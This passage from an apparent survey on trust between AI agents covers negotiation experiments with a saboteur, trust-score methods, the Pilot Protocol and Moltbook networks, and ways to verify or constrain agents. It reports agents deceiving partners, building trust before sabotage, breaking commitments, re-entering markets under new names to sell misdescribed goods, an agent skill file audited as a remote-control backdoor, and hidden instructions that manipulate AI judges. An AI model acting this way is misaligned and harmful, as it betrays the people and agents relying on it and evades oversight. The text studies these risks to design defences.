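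The researchers told some honest parties, the hard bargainers, to hold out for much more than their minimum, and told the others to accept any reasonable deal. One version of the experiment had two hard bargainers and the other had one. The same five parties played 20 different games in a row, and the researchers ran each sequence ten times. An agent could not see the transcripts of earlier games. It carried over only a trust score, between 0 and 1 and starting at 0.5, for each of the other parties.

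### Three ways to form a trust score

After each game, every agent read the public record and updated its scores by one of three methods.

With beta counts, the model counted good and bad events for each party. Accepting an offer that met the party's own stated conditions counted as good, and raising a new, unexplained objection after others had dealt with the old one counted as bad. Rejecting a deal did not count as bad in itself. A program then scaled the counts so that each game contributed one unit of evidence, reduced the weight of older evidence by 10%, and applied the beta formula. Three good events and one bad one in the first game would count as 0.75 and 0.25, giving a score of 1.75/3, or 0.58.

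With the rubric, the model calculated five measures for each party:

- how often it was one of the two parties whose rejections narrowly defeated a deal
- how much support its own proposals received
- how often it rejected a deal when at most one other voter did
- how often its own proposals failed by a single vote
- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities

The model set the weight of each of these measures and combined them into a rating z for the game. The new trust score was 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times z.

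With free judgement, the model chose z by its own criteria and then updated the score in the same way. The two models in the main tests gave about three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and almost none to obstruction.

### How quickly the agents found the saboteur

By the fifth game, the saboteur received the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

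The best method depended on the model. In all 20 games with two hard bargainers, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur in 98% of assessments with free judgement but only 74% to 77% with the rubric. Grok 4.1 Fast identified it in 96% to 97% with the rubric and 75% to 89% with free judgement. With beta counts, both models identified it in about 90% to 95%, so beta counts are the safest choice when nobody knows which method suits a model.

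With free judgement, agents also judged the same behavior differently depending on their role. In one set of runs, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while its more flexible parties gave it 0.31. Sarker and colleagues found that hard bargainers often took steady refusal as a sign of reliability. The rubric and beta counts each largely removed this difference because all agents then applied the same definition of trust.

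### When the scores led to more agreements

The researchers compared agents without scores, agents that saw their scores, and agents that also received guidance on using them. They told the third group that a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best available. They also warned that a distrusted party might vote no whatever was proposed, in which case a proposal had to satisfy everyone else. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in agreement.

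| Scores | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Beta counts | 53.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Beta counts, with guidance | 50.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| Rubric | 48.5 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Rubric, with guidance | 45.0 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
| Free judgement | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Free judgement, with guidance | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
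| All fixed at 0.5, with guidance | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Random, with guidance | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Scores without guidance did not significantly raise either model's agreement rate. With guidance, Grok reached agreement 9 to 23 percentage points more often than it did without scores. Gemini's largest gain with guidance was 16 points, but its rate was already 12 points higher with scores alone, though that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that scores help only with guidance therefore comes mainly from Grok.

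Two other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, reached agreement in about 95% of games without any scores. Scores could add little there.

### The trust–agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the agreement that a model loses by making poor use of the trust scores it has:

gap = highest agreement rate the model could reach with the same scores − actual agreement rate.

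The highest rate is the best that any instruction about using the scores could achieve. Nobody can try every instruction, but if one instruction improves the rate, the gap must be at least as large as that improvement. The researchers therefore took the scores that Grok had formed without guidance and gave them to Grok agents with guidance. With beta counts and one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%. The gap was thus at least 30.5 percentage points, and better use of the same scores would have prevented at least 47% of the failures (30.5/64.5). The gap was at least 28 points with the rubric and at least 16.5 points with free judgement.

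With two hard bargainers, the improvement was only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance. The guidance revealed no gap for Gemini, though a different instruction might reveal one.

Only part of the improvement came from knowing who the saboteur was. Grok reached agreement in 55.5% of games with guidance and random scores, perhaps because disregarding any one party makes the others more willing to settle. With one hard bargainer, the real scores did only 6 to 10.5 points better than random ones but, depending on the method, 12.5 to 16 or 17 points better than scores fixed at 0.5.

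### Why agents acted on what they knew in one game but not the other

Many failed negotiations came very close to a deal. An honest party proposed terms that every honest party could accept, but a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected them. When there were two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur already, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

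Acting on trust was simpler in Chen's game, where an agent that trusted its teammates could stop checking them and immediately save a coin. In the other experiment, a hard bargainer had to predict that the saboteur would vote no, realise that this used up the only rejection the deal allowed, and then accept less than it wanted. Accepting less also went against its instructions, which told it to give no weight to time running out. Gemini ignored or overrode its trust scores in 74% to 94% of the votes where its refusal blocked a deal, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok.

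The agents also remembered different things. Chen's agents carried a written summary from game to game, which could include what a partner had done and when. The negotiators had only a number, so they knew whom to distrust but not how that party had behaved.

Part of the contrast comes from how Chen measured trust. The experiment defined trust as checking less, so it could not detect an agent that had identified D as reliable but kept checking anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash took part in both studies. In the negotiations, it identified the saboteur almost every time with free judgement but made little use of the result. In the password game, it checked constantly, but it may also have identified who was reliable and failed to use the result.

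### Newer models and the value of a check

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models, most of them newer, on the difference between noticing evidence and acting well on it. They wrote 324 scenarios in which an agent makes three decisions in a row about relying on, checking or helping an imperfect partner. Each scenario states the probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the best choice exactly.

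| Model | Scenarios with all three choices optimal |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% |

In a separate test, each model saw pairs of histories that differed in how the partner had behaved. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its decision between histories exactly when it should have, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 86% of pairs. In one pair, an ordinary contract was best after the partner's success, and a contract with payment by results was best after a failure. Sonnet chose payment by results after the success and a still more protective guaranteed contract after the failure. It was right to choose more protection after the failure, but it chose more than it needed in both cases.

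Six of the models also regularly paid for tests that cost more than they were worth. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss from later mistakes by only 0.046, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. More than half of the unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if they were free, because no result could have changed the next decision.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score suggests that the failure to act on trust is not inherent in language models. But the scenarios stated how each partner's reliability could change, which an agent in an open system would have to work out for itself. When Chu and Huang told models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence, the models corrected some mistakes but made new ones so, as in the negotiations, a better estimate does not by itself produce a better decision.

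### If partners could change their names

Both experiments assume that the same partners return under the same names. In the negotiations, an agent's beta score for the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 on average. A newcomer starts at 0.5, so the saboteur would have gained almost nothing from a new name. However, an honest newcomer would have looked little better than the saboteur. With free judgement, Gemini lowered the saboteur's score to about 0.2, so a new name would have more than doubled it.

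In the password game, GPT-5.1 checked D about 0.56 times per game after D had failed once, but only 0.20 times when GPT-5.1 had no memory. A partner that had made a mistake could therefore be checked less by returning under a new name. Opus checked D about half as often after one early failure as it did without any history, so with Opus the partner would have done better to keep its name.

### A partner that behaves well until the stakes are high

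Neither study included a partner that builds up a good record to exploit it once. Chen's D came closest when it was right for three games and wrong in the next two. An agent following the earlier beta calculation would stop checking D after three correct games and so rely on its wrong answer in the fourth. The models became more careful afterwards. GPT-5.1 scored almost as well as when D failed in the first two games, and the Claude models scored slightly worse. But every game was worth the same, and if the fourth had been worth ten ordinary games, the extra checking would have come too late.

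The saboteur in the negotiations disguised its motives, but it tried to block a deal in every game, and all the games mattered equally. The update formulas show what would have happened if it had waited before turning on the others. Suppose a party earns only good evidence for 19 games and then betrays the others repeatedly. For the other two methods, the table uses a rating of 0.9 in each good game and 0 after each betrayal.

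| | Beta counts | Rubric or free judgement |
|---|---|---|
| After 19 good games | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| After one betrayal | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| After two | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| After three | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Honest parties had average beta scores of 0.75 to 0.80 in the experiment, so a party that had just betrayed everyone could still have a higher score than they did. The guidance that helped Grok could make the harm worse, because it encouraged agents to accept deals from parties with high scores. The reported results would probably not hold if agents dealt with such a party. Sarker and colleagues leave the study of adaptive adversaries to future work.

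*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers in groups of models that discuss a question before answering it. A single stubborn and persuasive agent could control the group's answer. Updating each agent's trust score according to its behavior limited this influence, even when attackers adapted their strategy. The system's owner set these scores by testing agents on questions with known answers, which strangers in an open network usually cannot do. Updating also limits only repeated attacks, because an agent's score can't fall until after its first betrayal.

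Some models adopt this strategy without instructions. In Ellawela's Avalon games, players on the hidden side can let early missions succeed to win trust and then sabotage later ones. They did so in 9 of 12 games (75%) when the model had a medium or high reasoning budget, compared with 36% of other five-player games with a low budget. These small samples suggest that agents that think for longer may be better at waiting to sabotage. Some players saw the danger, and one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

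An agent can also start to break its word more often without having planned to early on. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play a game in which everyone loses unless somebody volunteers to make a sacrifice. It went back on 10% of its announcements in the first round but 33% to 38% by the fifth, apparently because it had learned that others would volunteer. Its private plans had mentioned only 4.5% of these breaches, so even an agent that could read the plans would have had little warning. Models that broke their word had usually planned to, so this case was an exception.

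*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined such plans in a simulated market. The sellers ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and past ratings. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, all of them planned to exploit the end of the market, about 63% planned to return under a new identity, and 23% planned to exploit differences in transaction value. These figures describe stated plans, but the researchers also saw sellers re-enter the market and sell misdescribed goods.

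Deposits made cheating less attractive. A seller earned 4 by selling a good product honestly and 6 by selling a bad one as good. With a deposit of 8, a seller who cheated lost 2 if the buyer successfully challenged the sale, so cheating earned less than honesty on average if buyers challenged more than a quarter of the misdescribed goods. The average number of misdescribed goods sold fell from 46 to 14. But the deposits made no clear difference when the researchers told sellers that they faced a price war.

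## The Pilot Protocol: 626 agents choosing whom to connect to

Researchers assigned partners to the agents in these experiments, but agents in an open system can choose their own. A record of those choices might become a social graph where none existed before. The Pilot Protocol, a network for AI agents, keeps such a record. Two agents can exchange messages only after both have accepted a connection, called "trust" in the protocol. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) maps these connections among 626 agents and concludes that they had formed a social network that nobody designed.

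### What a trust link means

The network runs on top of the ordinary internet. According to *Pilot Protocol* (Teodor, 2026), the draft specification, which Calin also wrote, a central registry assigns each agent an address and stores its public key and its links. Two agents connect as follows:

1. One agent sends the other a request with a short reason.
2. The software approves the link automatically if the second agent has sent a request too, or if both belong to the same smaller network within the system. Otherwise, the request waits for the second agent's operator to approve or reject it.
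3. The registry stores the link, and the two agents can exchange encrypted messages until one of them revokes it.

A trust link is therefore permission to connect. It doesn't show that either agent has worked for the other, or that the work was good. The client from the first section could link to twenty cleaners and still not trust any of them with its data.

Later versions of the software also give each agent a reputation, called a polo score. An agent spends points when others work for it and earns them by completing tasks. Vulture Labs' *Pilot Protocol Agent Skill*, the instruction file for agents, gives the reward as

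(1 + log₂(1 + minutes of computing time)) × efficiency,

where efficiency depends on how promptly the agent accepts and starts the task. A job that takes 31 minutes of computing earns up to 6 points, and one that takes a minute earns up to 2. The formula ignores the quality of the result, so a cleaner could earn more by being slow.

The network had no payments and did not require newcomers to know anyone. Agents can keep their addresses, but one party can run several agents. The Pilot Protocol tutorial *Build an OpenClaw Agent That Self-Organizes on Pilot* shows how to start three from one computer. Everyone also has to trust the registry, because an attacker who took control of it could replace an agent's public key and impersonate that agent.

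### The snapshot of 11 February 2026

Calin could not read the encrypted messages and worked only from the registry's data.

| | |
|---|---|
| Registered agents | 626 |
| Links between different agents | 1,567 |
| Agents linked to themselves | 401 (64.1%) |
| Agents in the largest connected group | 412 (65.8%) |
| Agents with no link to any other agent | 66 (10.5%) |
| Average number of partners | 5.0 |
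| Agents that declared no capability | 264 (42.2%) |

The links were also highly clustered, meaning that an agent's partners were often linked to each other. An agent with four partners has six pairs of partners, and if three of those pairs are linked, its clustering is 0.5. The average in the snapshot was 0.373, about 47 times the roughly 0.008 expected in a random network with the same number of agents and links.

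A simple script could produce an even higher ratio without any agent choosing its partners. If it linked each new agent to the two that registered just before it, nearly every agent would have four partners and a clustering of 0.5, about 78 times the random figure. The ratio also depends on the size of the network. Ten separate copies of Calin's network, taken together, would have the same clustering but a ratio of about 470.

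A few agents had far more links than the rest, up to 39. Calin suggests that newcomers preferred agents that already had many links, a process called preferential attachment. This process usually gives early arrivals the most links, but the ten most connected agents registered after hundreds of others. The registry assigns addresses in order, and theirs are numbered between 763 and 1,001. Three of them are numbers 999, 1,000 and 1,001. One operator setting up three similar agents in a row would explain this more easily than three unrelated newcomers all becoming popular.

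Calin also reports that agents specialised in fields such as data analysis and wellness. These fields are groups of similar labels, which agents chose for themselves and nobody checked. The study does not establish whether agents with similar labels tended to link to each other.

### Choices or setup scripts

Several other patterns have explanations that do not require agents to choose their partners.

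| Observation | Calin's reading | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 64% of agents linked to themselves | A test of the handshake, a setup script or a signal of readiness | A shared setup script whose list of agents included the one running it |
| Many links joined agents with adjacent addresses | Agents trust others that joined at about the same time | Single operators registered batches of agents and linked them |
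| 42% declared no capability | General-purpose agents, or operators who chose not to declare any | Test agents, or agents that nobody had finished setting up |
| The registry had handled about 238 requests per agent | Active participation | Automatic signals that each agent sends every 30 seconds |

An agent that sends one signal every 30 seconds sends 238 in about two hours, so the total is weak evidence of what the agents were doing.

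Self-links are the hardest pattern to explain as a choice of useful partners, since an agent can always reach itself. *How Hundreds of Agents Autonomously Adopted Pilot*, Pilot Protocol's own account, describes them as health checks that the agents invented independently, but offers no evidence. Calin's paper calls their origin unclear. Agents that run on the same language model and read the same instructions might all have the same idea, but a script would produce the same record.

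Calin gives examples of links between agents with adjacent addresses, but not the total number. If agents had linked at random, there would be only about five such links, so the total would show whether there is a pattern to explain. It would not show whether the linked agents were newcomers connecting with each other or a batch with one owner. The registry's record of each agent's location on the internet could help distinguish the two, but Calin does not report how many links joined agents at the same location.

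### Who decided to join

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents that can install software and act without supervision. Calin states that the agents discovered the protocol and joined it without human direction, but also that people set up a minority of them by hand and that the data do not show which ones. The snapshot therefore cannot be used to test the claim that the network formed by itself.

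Calin works for Vulture Labs, which, according to the paper's acknowledgments, develops and operates the network. The company has an interest in showing that agents want its product, and it controls the data that could establish whether they do.

The paper's account of how the agents arrived is hard to reconcile with other records. It says they found the software on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons, and began installing it in mid-January. But ClawHub dates the listing for Vulture Labs' *Pilot Protocol* to 8 February, three days before the snapshot. By May, ClawHub had counted 2,111 downloads and only 80 installs. There may have been an earlier listing, ClawHub may miss many installs, and agents could also have used the company's separate installer.

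Agents that did join by themselves may still have accepted links without judging anyone. The current instruction file includes a sample script that approves every pending request and also accepts and runs incoming tasks. A security audit on ClawHub's *Pilot Protocol* (2026) page warned that this script amounts to a backdoor for controlling the agent remotely. The file also includes a request that agents recommend the software to others, which the audit compared to the behaviour of a computer worm. The file dates from April, so agents may have had different instructions in February, but an early version of Pilot Protocol's home page already offered newcomers a demonstration agent that accepted everyone.

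### What a finding about trust would need

The study shows which agents could contact which others on one day. It would need four more kinds of evidence to show that agents were choosing trustworthy partners.

First, Calin's data don't include job outcomes. If agents with many links completed jobs better than agents with few, the links would help a stranger decide whom to hire. The data don't even show which links the agents had used.

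The number of refusals matters as much, because the 1,567 links could have come from 1,600 requests or 100,000. If agents accepted nearly every request, a link would carry almost no information about the agent that received it.

The order of events would show whether agents linked before or after working together, and whether they dropped partners that let them down. The registry described in the April specification logs when agents create and revoke links, so the company could publish those records. The specification does not list refusals among the logged events.

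Finally, the study identifies no bad actors. A useful test would introduce agents that cheat and measure whether they lose links faster than honest agents, and whether agents that the cheaters have not yet cheated start to refuse them.

### Later figures

The network appears to have grown quickly, but the later figures come from the company and describe only its size, not how its agents were linked. In spring 2026, Calin claimed in the *Pilot Protocol* announcement on the website Product Hunt that more than 15,000 agents were online. The company's *Pilot MCP* page later put the network at 190,000 nodes.

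Pilot Protocol's *Changelog* (2026) reported in April that about 14,000 nodes were stuck on old versions that could not update themselves. If that figure and the claim of 15,000 agents online are from roughly the same period, most of the network may have been software that nobody was maintaining.

Two changes that month also made links weaker evidence of choice. The company released 60 ready-made sets, each starting three to five agents with the handshakes between them already arranged, which produces small, tightly linked groups without any decision by the agents. It also opened 30 networks that any agent can join. Under the specification, agents that share such a network approve each other automatically, so a cheat can become "trusted" by joining.

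### False identities and votes on Moltbook

Independent researchers have studied another large group of OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, the social platform where Chard and colleagues tried out Cairn's ratings. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post and vote. In its first weeks, the agents far outnumbered the parties behind them.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz, which found Moltbook's database unprotected. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent, so even a post under a familiar name could have come from someone else.

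Li tried to tell which agents were acting on their own. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt one at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the time between each agent's posts by the mean. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence. The rest were unclear.

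A single long gap can distort the measure. An agent that posts every four hours scores about 1.35 if one of its 30 gaps lasts 44 hours, and Moltbook was offline for about that long during the study. Li also uses the outage to support the method, but says in one place that human-run agents came back first and in another that automatic ones did. The exact shares are therefore doubtful. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a separate study, concluded that the amount of activity that came from human prompting cannot be determined from public traces alone.

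Evidence of coordination is stronger. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, almost all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined 27,269 agents and found signs of shared control in 13.7%, including one name with 141 numbered variants. That figure could be too high, because it counts agents that only replied to themselves, or too low, because a careful owner would vary the names and posting times.

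Votes were no more reliable. The four highest-scoring posts had between 585,886 and 730,718 points, over twenty times the number of agents in the dataset. Accounts in Li's group of four wrote three of those posts. One agent had also published a flaw in the vote counting, with working code that sent 50 votes at once. *Form Without Function* (2026) points to other problems, including weak account checks, very few downvotes and equal weight for every vote. These attacks can also end quickly. In *MoltGraph* (2026), 98% of the coordinated episodes detected lasted less than a day, so a reputation system that updated weekly would react too late.

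### Whether agents' own links could become a social graph

Links that agents form themselves can limit false identities only if honest agents refuse most strangers. If an attacker sends a request to all 626 agents in Calin's snapshot and each accepts 1% of strangers, the attacker gets about six links. If they all run the sample script, which accepts every request, the attacker gets 626 links and can do the same with every new identity.

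Moltbook's record of who replied to whom would not be a good substitute for the Pilot Protocol's record of connections. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted on Moltbook did so in both directions. Every link on the Pilot Protocol is mutual, but only because the rules require it. Li found that 86% of first contacts on Moltbook came from agents answering whatever new post appeared in their feed, so these contacts show what an agent happened to see.

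A more useful graph would link two agents only after they had completed work for each other, and would give the link more weight if they did so repeatedly. Agents with the same owner could still invent jobs for one another, but as with the work-based scores discussed alongside *Anduin*, those jobs would not bring them any closer in the graph to a client outside the group.

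## Proofs and limits on authority in place of trust

Experience, ratings, references and links help a client predict how an agent will behave. A client that cannot make a good prediction can instead verify the agent's work or limit the harm the agent could do. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares both options with four other bases for trust between agents.

### Six bases for trust

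- **Brief:** a signed credential, usually from an issuer the client trusts, that certifies something such as the agent's identity or skills.
- **Claim:** the agent's own description of its identity, skills and rules.
- **Proof:** evidence, which the client can check, that the agent took a certain action or ran a certain program.
- **Stake:** collateral that the agent loses if it misbehaves.
- **Reputation:** feedback from others that have dealt with the agent.
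- **Constraint:** technical limits on what the agent can do.

The table compares how they handle three problems. It follows Hu and Rong's analysis where that covers a problem, and the definitions elsewhere.

| Basis | False identities | Collusion | Misled language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Resists them if issuers check applicants | Fails if an issuer joins in | A model can't invent a valid credential, but others can still manipulate it later |
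| Claim | No protection | No protection | A model may claim skills it lacks |
| Proof | Works whoever the agent is | Little effect, unless agents vote on the result | Exposes false accounts of what ran, but a misled agent can prove that it carried out a harmful instruction |
| Stake | An attacker can spread its risk over many names | Judges of disputes can collude | Punishes errors only afterwards |
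| Reputation | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Filters out agents that others often mislead, but not before the first disaster |
| Constraint | Works if the limits cover all newcomers together | Colluding agents may combine their permissions | Blocks forbidden actions, but not harmful content in permitted ones |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and recommend relying on proof and stake for actions that could do serious harm. Agents without a payment system cannot post a stake, and an agent that can replace its name has no lasting reputation to lose. A credential helps only if the client already trusts the issuer, which requires a registered identity or a known relationship. Agents' claims about themselves only tell a client which agents might be worth testing. The main substitutes are therefore proof and limits on an agent's authority.

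Hu and Rong summarise the basic limitation of proofs as "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". One of their examples is the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard from Google, PayPal and others under which an agent presents a signed authorisation with each purchase. The signature proves that the user allowed the purchase, but the agent may have misunderstood what the user needed.

### Checking the result

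The simplest evidence is the finished work. Suppose a client asks a stranger for a program that sorts postal addresses by country. The client can run 200 tests in seconds and try another stranger if the program fails.

Passing the tests proves only that the program handled those 200 addresses correctly. A fault that affects one address in 10,000 has only a 2% chance of showing up in 200 random tests. A deliberate back door is even harder to find, because its author can make it respond to a single secret input. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input, but it depends on the specification being complete.

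Now suppose the client asks the stranger to find out why a shop is losing customers. No test can identify the right answer. The stranger's report might leave out a crucial fact, and finding the omission could take as much work as the research itself. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that a client can delegate formally verifiable code without trust, but that open-ended research needs a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

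They also recommend splitting a task until the client can verify each part. For the research report, the client could confirm that the sources exist, the quotations are accurate and the calculations give the same results when repeated. But the report could pass all these checks and still omit the evidence against its conclusion.

Another option is to let several agents judge the work and reward those that agree with the majority. Without payments, the client has little to reward them with, and one party that controls enough identities can form the majority. The work could also contain hidden instructions that manipulate an AI judge.

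### Repeating a sample of the work

A client that cannot judge a result directly can repeat some of the work and compare the answers. This is difficult with language models because the same model can answer the same request differently. Tiny rounding differences can change which token (a word or part of a word) the model chooses. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one request gave 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

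Their method allows for these differences:

1. The client and the agent agree on a model, its settings and a seed, a number that determines the model's random choices.
2. The agent generates an answer.
3. The client runs the answer through its own trusted copy of the model and works out which token it would have chosen at each point.
4. It measures how far the agent's tokens depart from its own choices, and flags the agent if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

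More than 98% of tokens matched when the agent was honest. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the full model from a version that stored its numbers less precisely. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, and the standard version of the method missed the smallest ones in one model when honest agents used different hardware. Checking also takes less compute than generating, since a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one.

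A match is strong evidence that the agent used the agreed model and settings, but not that its answer is right. The client also needs a copy of the model, which rules out agents whose owners keep their models secret. If the agent searched the web, it must have saved what it found, because the pages may have changed.

### How often to check without fines

A client can save effort by checking jobs at random. Suppose an agent gains 2 by cheating on a job. If the client catches it, the agent keeps the 2 but the client ends their relationship, which is worth 10 to the agent. If the client checks a fraction c of the jobs, the agent can expect to lose 10c by cheating. Cheating leaves the agent no better off when 10c is at least 2, so checking one job in five is enough.

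But the agent may be able to start again under a new name. If a fresh start is worth 8, being caught costs the agent only 2, and the client must check every job. In general, if g is the gain from cheating, V the value of the relationship and R the value of restarting, the client must check at least this fraction of jobs:

c = g / (V − R).

| Value of restarting | Loss when caught | Share of jobs to check |
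|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20% |
| 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 6 | 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | Even 100% is not enough |

In the last row, the client can still reject bad work, but the agent loses nothing by submitting it. With a payment system, a fine of 8 would bring the share in the fourth row back down to 20%.

If checking a job means doing it again, checking one in five adds a fifth to the work. If the client checks every job, it does all the work itself and gains nothing by delegating. Checks that miss some cheating must be more frequent. If each check catches only 80% of cheating, the 20% checking rate in the first row rises to 25%.

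The client can check less often if it makes restarting less valuable to the agent, for example by giving newcomers only small jobs. If this reduced the value of restarting from 8 to 5, the client would need to check only 40% of jobs, provided the agent couldn't predict which ones.

### Proving which program ran

An agent can also provide evidence of which program it ran, so the client does not have to repeat the work. A client could then test a program thoroughly once and rely on any agent that proves it is running the same program, even an agent with no history. The proof has to cover the agent's instructions as well as its model, because otherwise a well-tested model with secret instructions to deceive would pass.

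One form of evidence is a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that a certain program turned a certain input into a certain output, without revealing the program's private contents. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes far longer. Proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) took close to 15 minutes. Another system proved 86 to 174 tokens a minute, but for models about a fiftieth of that size or smaller. In *zkComposer* (2026), a model took 0.095 seconds to respond in ordinary use, and the proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds on the same machine, about 1,560 times as long.

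The computing time these proofs take is falling quickly. In August 2026, the company Attestable reported proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single processor. At that speed, a 2,000-token report would take about 38 seconds to prove. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists the conditions, including a 16,000-token limit on the text the model can consider and rounding to whole numbers in much of the calculation. Attestable had not named its proof system, so outsiders could not judge how hard it would be to forge a proof.

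A faster method is to record a fingerprint of every intermediate value in the calculation and reveal only a few of them for checking. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), recording the fingerprint took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof from an earlier system. The method is faster because it provides less cryptographic certainty than a full proof.

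The other form of evidence comes from hardware. Some chips can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *πCreds* (2026) explains that the manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses this key to sign each output together with a fingerprint of the program. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this protection slowed language models by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and by 30% to 40% with standard software. They did not test whether the protection withstands attacks.

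Hardware evidence is weakest when a stranger owns the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes attacks from 2025 in which researchers with physical access and about $1,000 of equipment extracted the keys and forged the evidence. One attack took about 15 minutes. Intel and AMD say that their chips are not designed to resist such attacks. The client therefore needs a data-centre operator it trusts to confirm that the machine is in a guarded building, so it depends on a registered identity again. FAR.AI, a research organisation, also notes in *AViD Workshop 2026* that current versions of this hardware are typically unsuitable for the largest models.

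Even perfect evidence would show only that a capable model wrote the research report with acceptable instructions. The report could still be wrong because the model overlooked something or relied on a false source.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Constraints can reduce the damage even when the client has no way to check the work. The client from the first section could apply them to its dataset as follows:

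- **A small first task:** the cleaner starts with 100 rows, without phone numbers or street addresses.
- **Narrow permissions:** it can read those rows but nothing else in the database, and its access ends with the job. If it hires a subcontractor, it can pass on only the access that the subcontractor needs.
- **Reversible actions:** it edits a copy, and the client keeps the original.
- **A cap on loss:** the client limits how much a bad job could cost, and raises the limit as the cleaner gains experience.

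Tomašev and colleagues call the gradual relaxation of such limits graduated authority. Oversight loosens too, until agents with good reputations work with little intervention. If an agent behaves suspiciously or its reputation drops suddenly, the system cancels its permissions and those of any agents it has hired.

Reversibility also determines how a client should respond to a failure. If a task is reversible, such as drafting an email, software can pass it to another agent. If the task is critical and irreversible, Tomašev and colleagues recommend stopping at once or asking a human.

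They give no formula for raising the cap, but one simple rule would be to keep the expected loss constant. For example, a client might accept an average loss of 5 per job and estimate the chance of failure with the beta formula.

| Good jobs so far, with no failures | Estimated chance of failure | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 10 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 50 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 500 |

This rule requires the client to recognise an agent from one job to the next, but not to know who owns it. An agent that changes its name goes back to a cap of 10. However, an attacker with ten new names could put 100 at risk at once, so the client also needs a limit on its total exposure to newcomers. Honest newcomers may then have to wait while the attacker uses up that limit.

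Caps also protect secrets poorly. Restoring the original file does not undo a leak of everyone's address, so the client has to withhold the addresses from the start. This can make the agent less useful. An agent cleaning the file without seeing addresses may fail to recognise that two records describe the same person, and a research agent without access to customer records may never find out why customers are leaving.

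### Earning authority on easy tasks

An agent might earn its authority on tasks that reveal little about how it would handle important ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Under the rule above, 98 trivial jobs would raise an agent's cap from 10 to 500. The agent might then prove incompetent at harder work, or it might have been waiting for a chance to steal.

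The first response is to replace the single score with separate credentials for different skills. A data-cleaning agent that had proved itself on restaurant lists would have no special authority over medical records. This helps expose incompetence, but a patient cheat can still earn the credential it needs by doing small jobs of the kind it plans to exploit.

They also suggest judging how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety rules. But they note that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it, and an agent waiting to cheat can follow every rule until it does.

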